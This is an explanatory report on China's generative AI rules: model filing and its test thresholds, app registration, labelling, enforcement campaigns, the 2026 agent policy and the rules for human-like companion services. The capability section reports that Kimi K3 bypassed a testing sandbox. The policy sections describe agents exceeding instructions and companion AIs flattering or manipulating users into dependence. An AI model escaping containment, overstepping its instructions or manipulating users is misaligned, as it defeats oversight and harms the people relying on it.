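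The Interim Measures set no deadline for the review. The CAC doesn't publish processing times, and its lists omit application dates, so outsiders can't calculate how long a review typically takes. It probably takes months rather than weeks, given the repeated consultations and tests, but an experienced applicant such as Tencent may well move faster than a start-up.

The public learns little from the result. Pi and colleagues note that regulators receive detailed technical information, while the published entries for algorithms include only basics such as the company, the product and its stated purpose. The CAC releases the lists as Word documents and provides no searchable database. It doesn't publish test scores, so a reader can see that a model passed but not by how much or after how many attempts.

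After a service opens, the company has ten working days to report changes to the information it filed, and under the national standard it should repeat its own safety assessment after an important update. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded a change to only one filed service. Developers revise their models far more often than that, so most revisions are probably assessed only by the company itself.

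A company that skips the procedure risks having its service suspended. The Interim Measures rely on the penalties in the cybersecurity, data security and other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct the violation or the case is serious. Some app stores also require a filing number before they list a new app. During the first phase of the campaign that began in April 2026, authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to the guide on Mondaq. That total covers every kind of violation, and the guide doesn't give a separate figure for products that lacked a filing.

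When Z.ai applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that it had to comply with half a dozen or more sets of AI rules. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a regulator's finding against it could bring "significant legal, financial and operational consequences".

### The tests in the national standard

The tests come from GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the *de facto* benchmark for model filing. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it, along with universities and state institutes.

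An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight concern "socialist core values", among them subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information;
- nine concern discrimination;
- five concern commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy, reputation and health;
- two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medicine and finance.

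| Subject | What the company prepares or samples | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A random sample before collection and another afterwards | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items for each type of data (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
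| Blocked keywords | At least 10,000, updated weekly | No pass rate |
| Model's answers | At least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, updated monthly; people check the answers to 1,000, and software checks 1,000 | At least 90% free of the listed risks in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, of which testers use 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, of which testers use 300 | No more than 5% refused |

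Only the 5 per cent limit on data sources and the 90 per cent pass rate for answers appear in the main text. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods, so regulators have some room to accept a different test.

A developer could pass the first refusal test by blocking every political question, but the second requires a general chatbot to answer questions about subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model therefore has to give acceptable answers on these subjects. Each test has 300 questions, and the model may answer up to 15 that it should refuse and refuse up to 15 that it should answer.

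The pass rate for answers is less strict than the keyword lists suggest, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower, but a service with tens of millions of users would still produce many such answers. The standard partly addresses this by requiring providers to screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter prohibited material and employ people to monitor the service.

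A more serious weakness is that the company writes its own questions. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but a high score on familiar questions is weak evidence of how the model will handle unfamiliar ones. Updating the bank monthly helps, as does testing by the provincial office if its officials use questions the company hasn't seen.

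### How many services have filed

Compliance Week, a trade publication, counted 346 filed services by April 2025. The later totals come from Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announcements reported in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), the guide on Mondaq, Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and a September report. The most recent figure is from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

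| Date | Services filed in total | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 346 | – |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 402 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 48 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 72 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 120 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 |

There were 497 new filings in the ten months to October 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. The pace rose sharply after April, when the campaign against unfiled services began. The campaign probably led some existing services to file, though market growth would have raised the numbers anyway.

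These are counts of services, few of which are frontier models. The September and October additions included three services that run on phones and one designed for human-like interaction. Beijing alone had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, about 30 per cent of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). No country has that many frontier laboratories. Most applicants have far weaker systems than DeepSeek's, but they go through the same filing process and the standard sets the same pass rates for them.

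### What the tests leave out

The 31 risks don't include a model's ability to break into computer networks, help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. The closest entries include promoting terrorism and endangering another person's health, and a tester could write a question about making a pathogen under either heading. But such a question would measure whether the model refuses, not what it could do for someone who got round the refusal.

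The difference is largest for agents and open weights. To find out whether a model can attack a network, testers have to give it tools and a practice target and see how far it gets. The filing standard contains no such test. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it) at Britain's AI Security Institute. Checking a model's answers to 2,000 questions for subversion, discrimination and privacy violations would be unlikely to reveal such behaviour. Once a developer has published the weights, users can retrain the model to stop refusing, so a 95 per cent refusal rate protects mainly people who use the official service.

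Parts of the standard go beyond content. Developers must look for hidden backdoors in the model, audit the software it depends on, keep training systems separate from those that serve users, and watch for attacks through user input. These measures protect the model from outsiders but don't establish whether it could harm others.

Police inspections in 2026 suggest that companies have followed the same priorities. ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) reproduces the findings that the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published on 6 December about AI services that had already filed or registered. The bureau wrote that most operators still focused on making models "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable control over how outputs and data were used. More than 60 per cent of the companies had problems with the sources, annotation or use of training data. One leading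 developer left the training and vetting of outsourced annotators entirely to its supplier, although the filing standard requires providers to make sure that annotators are trained and assessed.

The bureau called filing an entry procedure, not proof of safety. Its findings support that even for data, which the filing tests cover in the most detail. But they don't show how many of these faults existed when the companies filed, since a company may have passed honestly and become careless later.

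### Whether the gate could test for dangerous capabilities

An August 2026 opinion article in Compliance Week argued that the pre-release review could be extended from content to capability with "no new legal theory, only new standards". Regulators would have to define which models trigger the extra review and what evidence developers must file, including disclosures about advanced cyber capabilities. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and proposes that China require every frontier company to publish a safety policy, test new models for dangerous capabilities and take set precautions if the tests find them.

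The claim about the law is largely right for public services. Article 17 leaves the content of the security assessment to other state provisions, and Article 19 already requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms and give inspectors technical help. TC260, the committee responsible for the filing standard, could add a capability test without waiting for the legislature.

But new standards alone couldn't extend the Interim Measures to models that the public cannot use. A developer can lose control of a model during training or testing, before there is a service to file. The trigger in Article 17 also doesn't depend on a model's capability. A specialised hacking model sold to three security firms might not need to be filed, while a harmless poetry chatbot would. Covering the hacking model would require an amendment to the measures or a separate rule, a larger step than Compliance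 Week's phrase implies.

Technical capacity is also a constraint. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify even current submissions, and capability tests need more computing power and more specialised staff than a list of questions does. China has people who can do some of this work. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term.

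An institute under the MIIT began work on a safety benchmark in July 2026, which is the best indication so far of official intentions. The institute said that existing frameworks were no longer adequate. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will combine automated stress tests with human checks and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. This would be an improvement on questions written by the developer.

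The benchmark would still mostly measure the same things as the filing standard. It is to cover 31 risks in five categories, as the standard does, and the institute building it helped draft the standard. The match could be a coincidence, but the benchmark's six dimensions don't suggest a new interest in cyberattacks or weapons.

Chinese officials are paying more attention to dangerous AI capabilities, but they have not added them to the filing tests. The September 2025 revision of the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework expanded its coverage of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). A draft standard of July 2026 would grade AI applications on five levels of risk, including risks to the physical world, according to China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification*. In September a senior CAC official,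 Wang Lihong, warned about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems, and China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

Chinese developers publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Companies may have run other tests privately, and results from the filing procedure stay with the regulator. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, and that no binding rule set duties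 according to a model's capability.

By November, some laboratories were limiting their models' cyber capabilities. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson link this restraint to the October proposal on export controls and don't mention the filing procedure as a cause.

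## The rules for embedding a model in a product

No Chinese law or regulation deals specifically with embedding a model in an app, a device or another company's service. The CAC acted under the Interim Measures of 2023 when it first cleared models made for smartphones in July 2026. A product maker has to work out its duties from those measures, the CAC's notices on filing, the labelling rules of 2025 and any rules for its own industry. Most of these duties fall on the maker even when another company trained the model and runs it.

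### Six ways to build the same feature

If a travel company in Hangzhou wants to add a trip planner to an app that anyone in China can download, the procedure depends mainly on who runs the model and whether anyone has changed its weights.

| How the company builds the planner | Procedure | Authority | Where practice varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a filed model through an API, unchanged | Application registration | CAC notices under the Interim Measures | Papers and testing differ by province |
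| Adds prompt templates or document retrieval | Usually registration | The same notices | Local offices judge retrieval case by case |
| Fine-tunes a filed model | Most likely full model filing | Article 17, as the CAC applies it | How small a change counts |
| Installs an open-weight model on its own servers | Full model filing | Article 17, as the CAC applies it | Whether an unaltered copy of a filed model could be registered instead |
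| Calls a foreign model with no filing | No registration possible; full filing in theory | Articles 17 and 20 | Little sign of variation |
| Lets only its own staff use the planner | Neither | Article 2 | What counts as "the public" |

The table largely follows Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, an August 2026 guide published by AppInChina, a company that sells help with these procedures. The guide is good evidence of how practitioners read the rules, but it has no legal force, and AppInChina benefits if the rules look demanding.

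The first case is the simplest. A guide from the Guangzhou city government describes registration as the procedure for public services that "directly" call a filed model through an API or by other means. The travel company hasn't trained anything, so officials review its app and mostly don't examine the model's training data. The company still has to check that the exact model it is buying is on the CAC's list. A developer may have several models under separate filings, and the version sold through the API may not be the one that passed.

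A prompt template is fixed text that the app adds to each request, such as an instruction to discuss only travel. It does not change the model's weights, so registration should still be enough. Document retrieval is harder to classify. The app searches a collection of documents, such as hotel listings, and passes relevant extracts to the model with the user's question. The model is unchanged, but its answers now depend on the collection. If the collection is full of prohibited articles, the model could repeat them even if it would not otherwise produce such content. In *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, Sabio advises companies to settle this with the local CAC office before they rely on registration.

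Fine-tuning means training a model further on the company's own examples, which changes its weights. Sabio treats even LoRA as capable of creating a distinct model. LoRA needs little computing power because it trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. One reason to treat a fine-tuned model as distinct is that further training can weaken the refusals that the filing tests measured. But this means a travel company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand of its own itineraries may have to go through the same tests as DeepSeek. Many companies will presumably make do with prompts and retrieval, even where fine-tuning would give a better product.

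The travel company could download an open-weight model identical to the one behind a filed chatbot, run it unaltered and still need its own filing. This makes some sense, because a filing also covers the keyword lists, screening and monitoring around a model, which don't come with the download. The phrase "by other means" in the definition of registration could arguably cover an unaltered copy of a filed model, but a company would need its provincial office to agree.

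A foreign model without a filing doesn't qualify for the lighter route, even if a Chinese company operates the app. The full route requires detailed evidence about training data that only the foreign developer holds. Few developers are likely to hand this over for one customer's app.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts internal use from both procedures. The exemption is narrower than it looks, for reasons beyond the dispute over business customers. Han Kun (2023), a commentary by the law firm, warns that a test version can count as a public service once it has enough users. A company that "wraps" or "nests" someone else's model inside its own product may also count as a provider itself, in which case it can't pass the duties back to the developer.

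### What registration requires

Under the Guangzhou guide, companies submit much the same documents for registration as for a full filing, except for the security assessment report. They also provide two kinds of test account, one with the company's content filters on and one with them off, which lets officials see how much of the product's good behaviour comes from the model and how much from the filters.

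Sabio also lists the contract with the model's developer, a description of how data flows through the product, and procedures for complaints and incidents. China has no national checklist for registration, so the provincial office decides what to require. Sabio suggests allowing several weeks to several months. The controls described in the application must also work in the live product, or the office may send the application back.

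A successful applicant receives a launch number (上线编号). According to Digital Policy Alert, the product must display this number with the model's name, as a filed service does. This is often the only way for users to learn whose model they are using. It also lets a regulator compare the stated model with the CAC's list, though a correct number doesn't prove that the app is using that model.

Registration doesn't replace algorithm filing. Han Kun's 2026 overview says that if a service can influence public opinion, the rules on synthetic media require both the company that offers it and the company that supplies the technology to file. The trip planner could therefore have four entries in official records: the developer's model filing, the travel company's registration and an algorithm filing by each of them.

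App stores provide a further check. The 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content require a store reviewing an app to ask whether it generates content with AI and, if so, to verify the developer's labelling materials. Sabio reports that stores may also ask for the registration number. A small developer may face these checks long before it hears from the CAC, since an app has few other ways to reach users if the main stores refuse it.

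The company's duties continue after launch. A new model, type of output or source of documents can require an update, a fresh registration or a full filing. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* also describes a September 2025 rule that requires ordinary network operators to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial CAC office within four hours.

### How many products have registered

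The totals below come from the CAC, as reported by Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex (2025), Sabio and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The April 2026 total is the February figure plus that period's 49 registrations.

| Date | Applications registered in total | Added since the previous row |
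|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 105 | – |
| 30 June 2025 | 233 | 128 |
| 31 December 2025 | 435 | 202 |
| 28 February 2026 | 481 | 46 |
| 30 April 2026 | 530 | 49 |
| 30 June 2026 | 598 | 68 |
| 31 August 2026 | 731 | 133 |
| 31 October 2026 | 955 | 224 |

In the first half of 2026, new model filings outnumbered registrations in every two-month period. Registrations overtook filings in July and August, and in September and October there were 224 registrations and 133 filings. This was probably both because more companies were building on existing models and because the campaign that began in April targeted missing registrations.

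The registered products vary widely. Sabio's selection from May and June 2026 includes a songwriting tool from Tencent Music, an assistant from the appliance maker Gree, customer service at the ride-hailing company Didi, Beijing's 12345 citizen hotline and a tool from a hospital of traditional Chinese medicine in Gansu. Few of their owners could have trained a competitive model, and registration lets them use one without training their own.

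The total still looks low for a country where, according to ABC Color, more than 700 million people used generative AI by the end of June. In January 2026, when the whole country had about 435 registered applications, the Beijing municipal government claimed that the city's main AI companies had served over 30,000 institutions. Many of those institutions will have used the models only internally, and others will have filed their own models, so the difference doesn't show how many products evaded registration. But it is large enough that many products that should have registered may not have.

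### Labelling what the product generates

Since 1 September 2025, services that generate content with AI have had to label it in two ways. The first is an explicit label that people can see or hear, such as a notice beside a text, a mark on an image, or a spoken or on-screen notice with audio. Videos need an explicit label in the opening frames and around the player. The second is an implicit label in the file's metadata (descriptive information stored with the file) that identifies the content as AI-generated. The mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 sets the technical details.

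The model developer's labels may not be enough for a product that embeds the model. If the travel company's app turns a generated itinerary into a PDF, the conversion can remove the metadata, and the company has to put it back. Sabio says labels must survive downloading, copying and export, so the company has to test each way content leaves the app.

Platforms that distribute content must also look for the metadata and tell viewers when they find it. That works only if one company's software can read another's labels. Mondaq reports that the CAC's Shanghai office helped set up an alliance in which more than 30 companies test whether they can recognise each other's implicit labels.

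Under a large exception in the measures, a provider may supply content without the explicit label if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. Metadata is also easy to remove, for example by taking a screenshot. The labels are therefore more useful for tracing careless users and large platforms than for stopping someone who means to deceive.

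### How Apple brought its AI features to China

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's phones and computers, reached American users in 2024. It took about two more years to satisfy China's rules.

Early reports said that Apple had to use a Chinese model. The Mac Observer's *Apple Intelligence Nears China Launch as Alibaba Adapts Qwen3 for Apple Devices* (2025) said that local rules required a domestic partner and that Apple reportedly considered ByteDance and Baidu before it chose Alibaba. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, said that Apple's own models would stay on the device, Alibaba would add a layer that censored their output, and Baidu would handle visual search. The arrangement would apply only to devices bought in China.

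The Interim Measures do not require companies to use a Chinese model, and later events suggest that the condition was a completed filing. On 8 July 2026 Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed one for a model named Apple Intelligence. A week later the CAC included it in a published list of seven services that run on phones. 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* attributes the other six to Huawei, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi, Samsung and Nubia. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) described this approval as the first time the regulator had cleared models tailored to smartphones.

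So Apple, like Siemens before it, got its own model cleared through a Chinese company. That model may differ from the one Apple uses elsewhere. Reuters reported in August that Apple was training a large language model specifically for China, according to UA.News' *Apple to launch Apple Intelligence in China with iOS 27.3*.

Apple's filing number contains the digits 20250616, which read as 16 June 2025. If the application opened that day, the review took almost thirteen months.

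Phones sold in China also need a network access permit from the MIIT, so the CAC's clearance wasn't the last step. On 29 September, the permit records for the iPhone 15 Pro and later models changed. ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) found that they now listed three AI model filing numbers, for Apple Intelligence, Alibaba's Qwen and Alibaba's image and video generator Tongyi Wanxiang. The records for the ordinary iPhone 15, which can't run the features, didn't change. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026) adds that the new iPhone Duo had held a trial permit since 2 September.

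No published rule appears to require model numbers in a phone's permit record, but including them gives the MIIT a way to delay a phone whose models lack a filing. Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* describes the change as the ministry's approval of Alibaba's models, citing the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

On 31 October, Apple and Alibaba announced the launch of Qwen in Apple Intelligence, with developer testing from 4 November and a public release planned for December with iOS 27.3. Global Times' *Alibaba, Apple partner to bring Qwen to Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that Apple's own models handle features such as notification summaries, live translation and rewriting, while Siri can call on Qwen for broader questions. Users have to switch Qwen on, and Apple asks for their consent before it sends Qwen a question, document or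 image. Alibaba says it won't train its models on these requests or on the answers.

Chinese users get fewer features than Americans do. Appleosophy's *Apple Intelligence Is Coming to iPhone in China* (2026) notes that the launch leaves out Siri AI and the other new features Apple presented in June 2026. Global Times reports that support for iPads and Macs will follow only "after the necessary approvals", so the July filing for phones evidently doesn't cover every device Apple sells.

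Few foreign companies could copy this route. Apple had a Chinese subsidiary that could apply, its own model to file and enough money to wait. A smaller company would find it far easier to drop its usual model in China and call one that has already been filed.

Car makers can also file their own model or use one that is already filed. Xiaomi, which makes electric cars as well as phones, completed a filing for a generative AI service in the second quarter of 2025, according to MLex. BMW announced in March 2025 that the assistant in its new Chinese-built cars would use Alibaba's Qwen. Using a filed model should spare BMW the training-data review, but Sabio lists in-vehicle assistants among the features that may need registration.

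### Finance, and servers sold with a model installed

Registering with the CAC doesn't exempt a company from its industry regulator's rules. Article 2 of the Interim Measures allows separate rules for news, film and the arts. Finance has older rules that weren't written for language models.

The 2018 guidelines on asset management, which the central bank issued with the financial regulators, require a company to hold an investment adviser's licence to offer "intelligent" investment advice. An institution that uses AI to manage clients' money must report the model's main parameters and the main logic of its asset allocation to its regulator. It must also warn clients about the algorithm's flaws and intervene if the system disrupts the market.

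These duties suited the automated advisers of the time, which followed formulas that a company could write down, but they are a poor fit for a language model because none of its billions of parameters explains a recommendation. Southern Asset Management registered a financial assistant with the CAC in May or June 2026. If the assistant only explains the company's funds, the 2018 duties probably don't apply. If it tells customers what to buy, they probably do, and registering with the CAC would not protect the company from the financial regulator.

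Banks and insurers are subject to a more modern rule, in the data security measures that the National Financial Regulatory Administration issued in December 2024. When they use AI in their business, they must explain how data affects its decisions, monitor the results and plan how to continue without it. To comply, a bank that embeds an outside developer's model therefore needs more than a filing number from the developer.

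Chinese suppliers also embed models without using an API. They sell servers with a model already installed, known as "large model all-in-one machines", to customers such as hospitals and government offices that want to keep their data on site. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reported at the end of 2025 that the standards committee TC260 was planning practical guidelines for these machines. Such guidelines are not binding, but buyers can write them into contracts.

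For now, a hospital that lets only its doctors use such a machine needs no filing or registration. If it opens the same machine to patients through an app, it is probably offering a public service with an independently installed model, which requires a full filing. In either case, the supplier must repair security defects under the Cybersecurity Law, but a machine cut off from the internet may not receive the repair unless someone visits the site.

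### Campaigns against non-compliant products

The CAC enforces these rules mainly through campaigns, in which local offices and large platforms spend a few months looking for listed violations. The 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI had two phases. The first targeted unfiled products, the tutorials and goods that helped people make them, poor control of training data and missing labels. It also covered safeguards in medicine, finance and services for children. The second targeted uses of AI such as spreading rumours, impersonating others and running fake accounts.

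In June 2025 the CAC reported that the first phase had removed or otherwise dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs and agents. Mondaq reports that by the same month, platforms working under the CAC's Shanghai office had removed over 2,700 agents and more than 820,000 pieces of content, and had acted against over 1,400 accounts. Fifteen large platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Pinduoduo, did much of this work. If the national total includes the Shanghai agents, Shanghai accounted for about three-quarters of it. That could reflect the number of AI companies there, a more active office or a looser way of counting.

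The first phase of the 2026 campaign had a total of more than 14,000, four times the 2025 figure, but the 2026 total includes websites, so the true increase may be smaller. Neither figure separates violations by type, so outsiders can't work out how often regulators punish a failure to register.

In June 2025 the Shanghai office summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with fictional characters, after its characters produced vulgar content. Mondaq finds that published administrative penalties are mainly for content safety failures and missing filings or registrations. Sabio lists the usual consequences as a summons, an order to correct the fault, a warning, or the suspension or removal of the product.

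### How a product can escape the rules

The simplest way for a company to evade the ban on unfiled foreign models is to hide that it uses one. A user's question goes from the app to the company's own server, which can pass it to a model abroad and return the answer under a Chinese model's name. Nothing on the user's screen would reveal the switch. A company could also use the filed model while officials are testing and change it afterwards. Inspectors could find evidence of this in server logs or payment records, but they would first need a reason to look. An answer that names a foreign developer might give them one, but it would prove little, because Chinese models also sometimes misstate which company made them.

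False descriptions of a product are harder to police because the categories are vague. A company can call its service internal when franchisees, contractors or customers' staff also use it, describe a large public launch as a test, or register a fine-tuned model as a plain API call. Sabio lists the last of these among the common mistakes in applications, but some applicants may be doing it on purpose. The police inspections published in December 2026 examined services that had already filed or registered, so they provide no evidence about companies that claimed to need neither.

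Provincial differences add to the problem. The Guangzhou guide describes a single route for filings and registrations, in which the province sends the case to the central CAC for a second review, but the CAC's own notices leave registration to local offices. Either Guangdong is stricter than it needs to be or the guide has merged two procedures, and an applicant can't tell which without phoning to ask. Beijing had 147 registered applications in January 2026, about a third of the national total, so a few offices have far more experience than the rest. Companies apply where they are registered, so a group with subsidiaries in several provinces has some choice of regulator.

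## Added rules for AI agents and human-like services

Filing, registration and labelling concern what a model generates. In spring 2026 Chinese regulators addressed two kinds of product that do more than generate content. AI agents carry out tasks for the user, such as booking a train, and companion apps imitate a person to whom the user may become attached. Regulators issued a policy document without penalties for agents and binding rules with fines for companion apps, so China's AI-specific rules are stricter for companion apps than for agents that spend the user's money.

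### The agent policy of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full. The opinions define agents as intelligent systems "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". An official gives phone assistants and cloud-based agents as examples in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). A chatbot that only answers questions probably falls outside the definition because it doesn't execute anything. The definition doesn't specify how much autonomy a product needs to count as an agent.

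Most of the document promotes agents. Nineteen of its 38 items list uses for them, from factory scheduling to court paperwork, and ten deal with safety and governance. The CAC official linked the policy to a State Council target for adoption of agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027.

Item 8 lists "loss of operational control" as a risk, along with data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. The policy doesn't define the term. The CAC official used a similar term, behavioural loss of control (行为失控), alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. Both terms seem to refer to an agent exceeding its instructions in ordinary use, for example by deleting files it was told to sort. They could also cover a system that escapes human control altogether, but the policy doesn't specifically address that case.

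Item 2 calls for better ways to detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. With the deleted files, that would mean noticing that the agent is emptying a folder, pausing it, cutting off its access and restoring what it removed. In the bilingual text published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, this wording appears in a passage on building better software tools, in the chapter on technical foundations. It sets an aim for research without naming anyone who must meet it. The text doesn't support a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, which said that "the rules require developers" to improve these abilities.

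Item 6 divides decisions into those that only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation and those that the agent may take alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them. The three agencies didn't say which decisions belong in each group, so a developer can't tell from the policy whether an agent may send an email or make a payment without asking.

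Item 11 sets tiers of supervision. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the sector's own regulator are to decide where agents may operate, and to use filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the policy relies mainly on companies' self-assessments, reporting and platform rules. Item 4 adds a plan to explore registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and hold information about their developers. If built, these platforms would make it easier to identify who is responsible for an agent that misbehaves on someone else's website.

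### What the policy can compel

Reuters called the document both "policy" and "rules", while Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) used "guidelines", which is more accurate. The document is a policy opinion, so it creates no direct duties for companies, and it sets no fines or date of entry into force. Even the filing and recalls in item 11 are to follow existing laws, regulations and standards, so a regulator needs a legal basis outside the document to order a recall.

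The policy may still have practical effects. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners quoted in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, describes it as a supporting document for the State Council's 2025 "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. He thinks it is aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platforms that need rules for pilots and testing, and he expects legislation to settle the common legal questions later. A state-owned bank, for example, could contractually require a supplier to provide an agent that gives the user the final say.

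The government had used much stronger powers over an agent company just over two weeks earlier. China Policy notes that the office for security reviews of foreign investment blocked a foreign acquisition of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. That decision was about who owns the technology and did not limit what the agent could do.

### Services that imitate a person

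The *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* are a departmental rule and bind companies directly. The CAC issued them on 10 April 2026 with the NDRC, the MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator. They took effect on 15 July.

The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research unless these involve such interaction. An AI mathematics tutor is normally exempt, but one that regularly acts as a pupil's best friend may not be. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures don't mention foreign providers and suggests that, unlike the 2023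 measures on generative AI, they are unlikely to cover services run from abroad.

The main duties concern attachment and harm. Providers may not flatter users so much that they become dependent, manipulate them into unreasonable decisions or design the service to replace human contact. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI and let them leave easily, so an AI companion may not plead with a user who wants to log off. If a user appears to be in danger of suicide or serious financial loss, the provider must step in and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

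The rule on reminders after every two hours of continuous use is easy to misread. Latham & Watkins links the reminder to users who show signs of dependence. In the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, which covers all 32 articles, the reminder applies to every user, and only an additional warning depends on such signs.

The strictest rules protect minors. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode. In this mode, guardians can receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

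These protections conflict somewhat with privacy, which the measures also require providers to protect. A company can't recognise a suicidal user or a child posing as an adult without analysing intimate conversations. The measures limit what happens to the data afterwards. Users can copy or delete their chat histories, and a provider needs separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in those histories, unless a law or regulation provides otherwise.

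A provider must assess its service's safety and send the report to the provincial CAC office in any of these cases:

- it launches a human-like service or adds such a feature to an existing product;
- new technology changes the service significantly;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- there is a risk to national security or the public interest;
- the CAC or another competent authority requires it.

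Every launch requires an assessment, even for small services. A companion app that grows quickly would need another when it reaches either user threshold. The assessment report must cover the handling of training data, responses to users in crisis, the age and usage time of users, and the protection of minors and elderly people. Provincial offices review the reports every year and can inspect the company on site. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filings, in addition to any application registration.

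The fines are small, at most a fiftieth of the highest fine in the Cybersecurity Law. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can order a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, to stop the service and pay RMB 10,000–100,000. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is RMB 100,000–200,000.

Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for defining terms loosely and leaving the position of regulated companies unclear. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. The distinction matters for models embedded in products, because the measures don't define "provider". A company that runs a companion app is clearly a provider, but it is less clear whether the laboratory that supplies the model through an API is also one. Dong and Wang also want protections for vulnerable users to take account of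 mental condition. The present rules identify vulnerable groups mainly by age, although a lonely adult may become as dependent as a teenager.

### How the large chatbots responded

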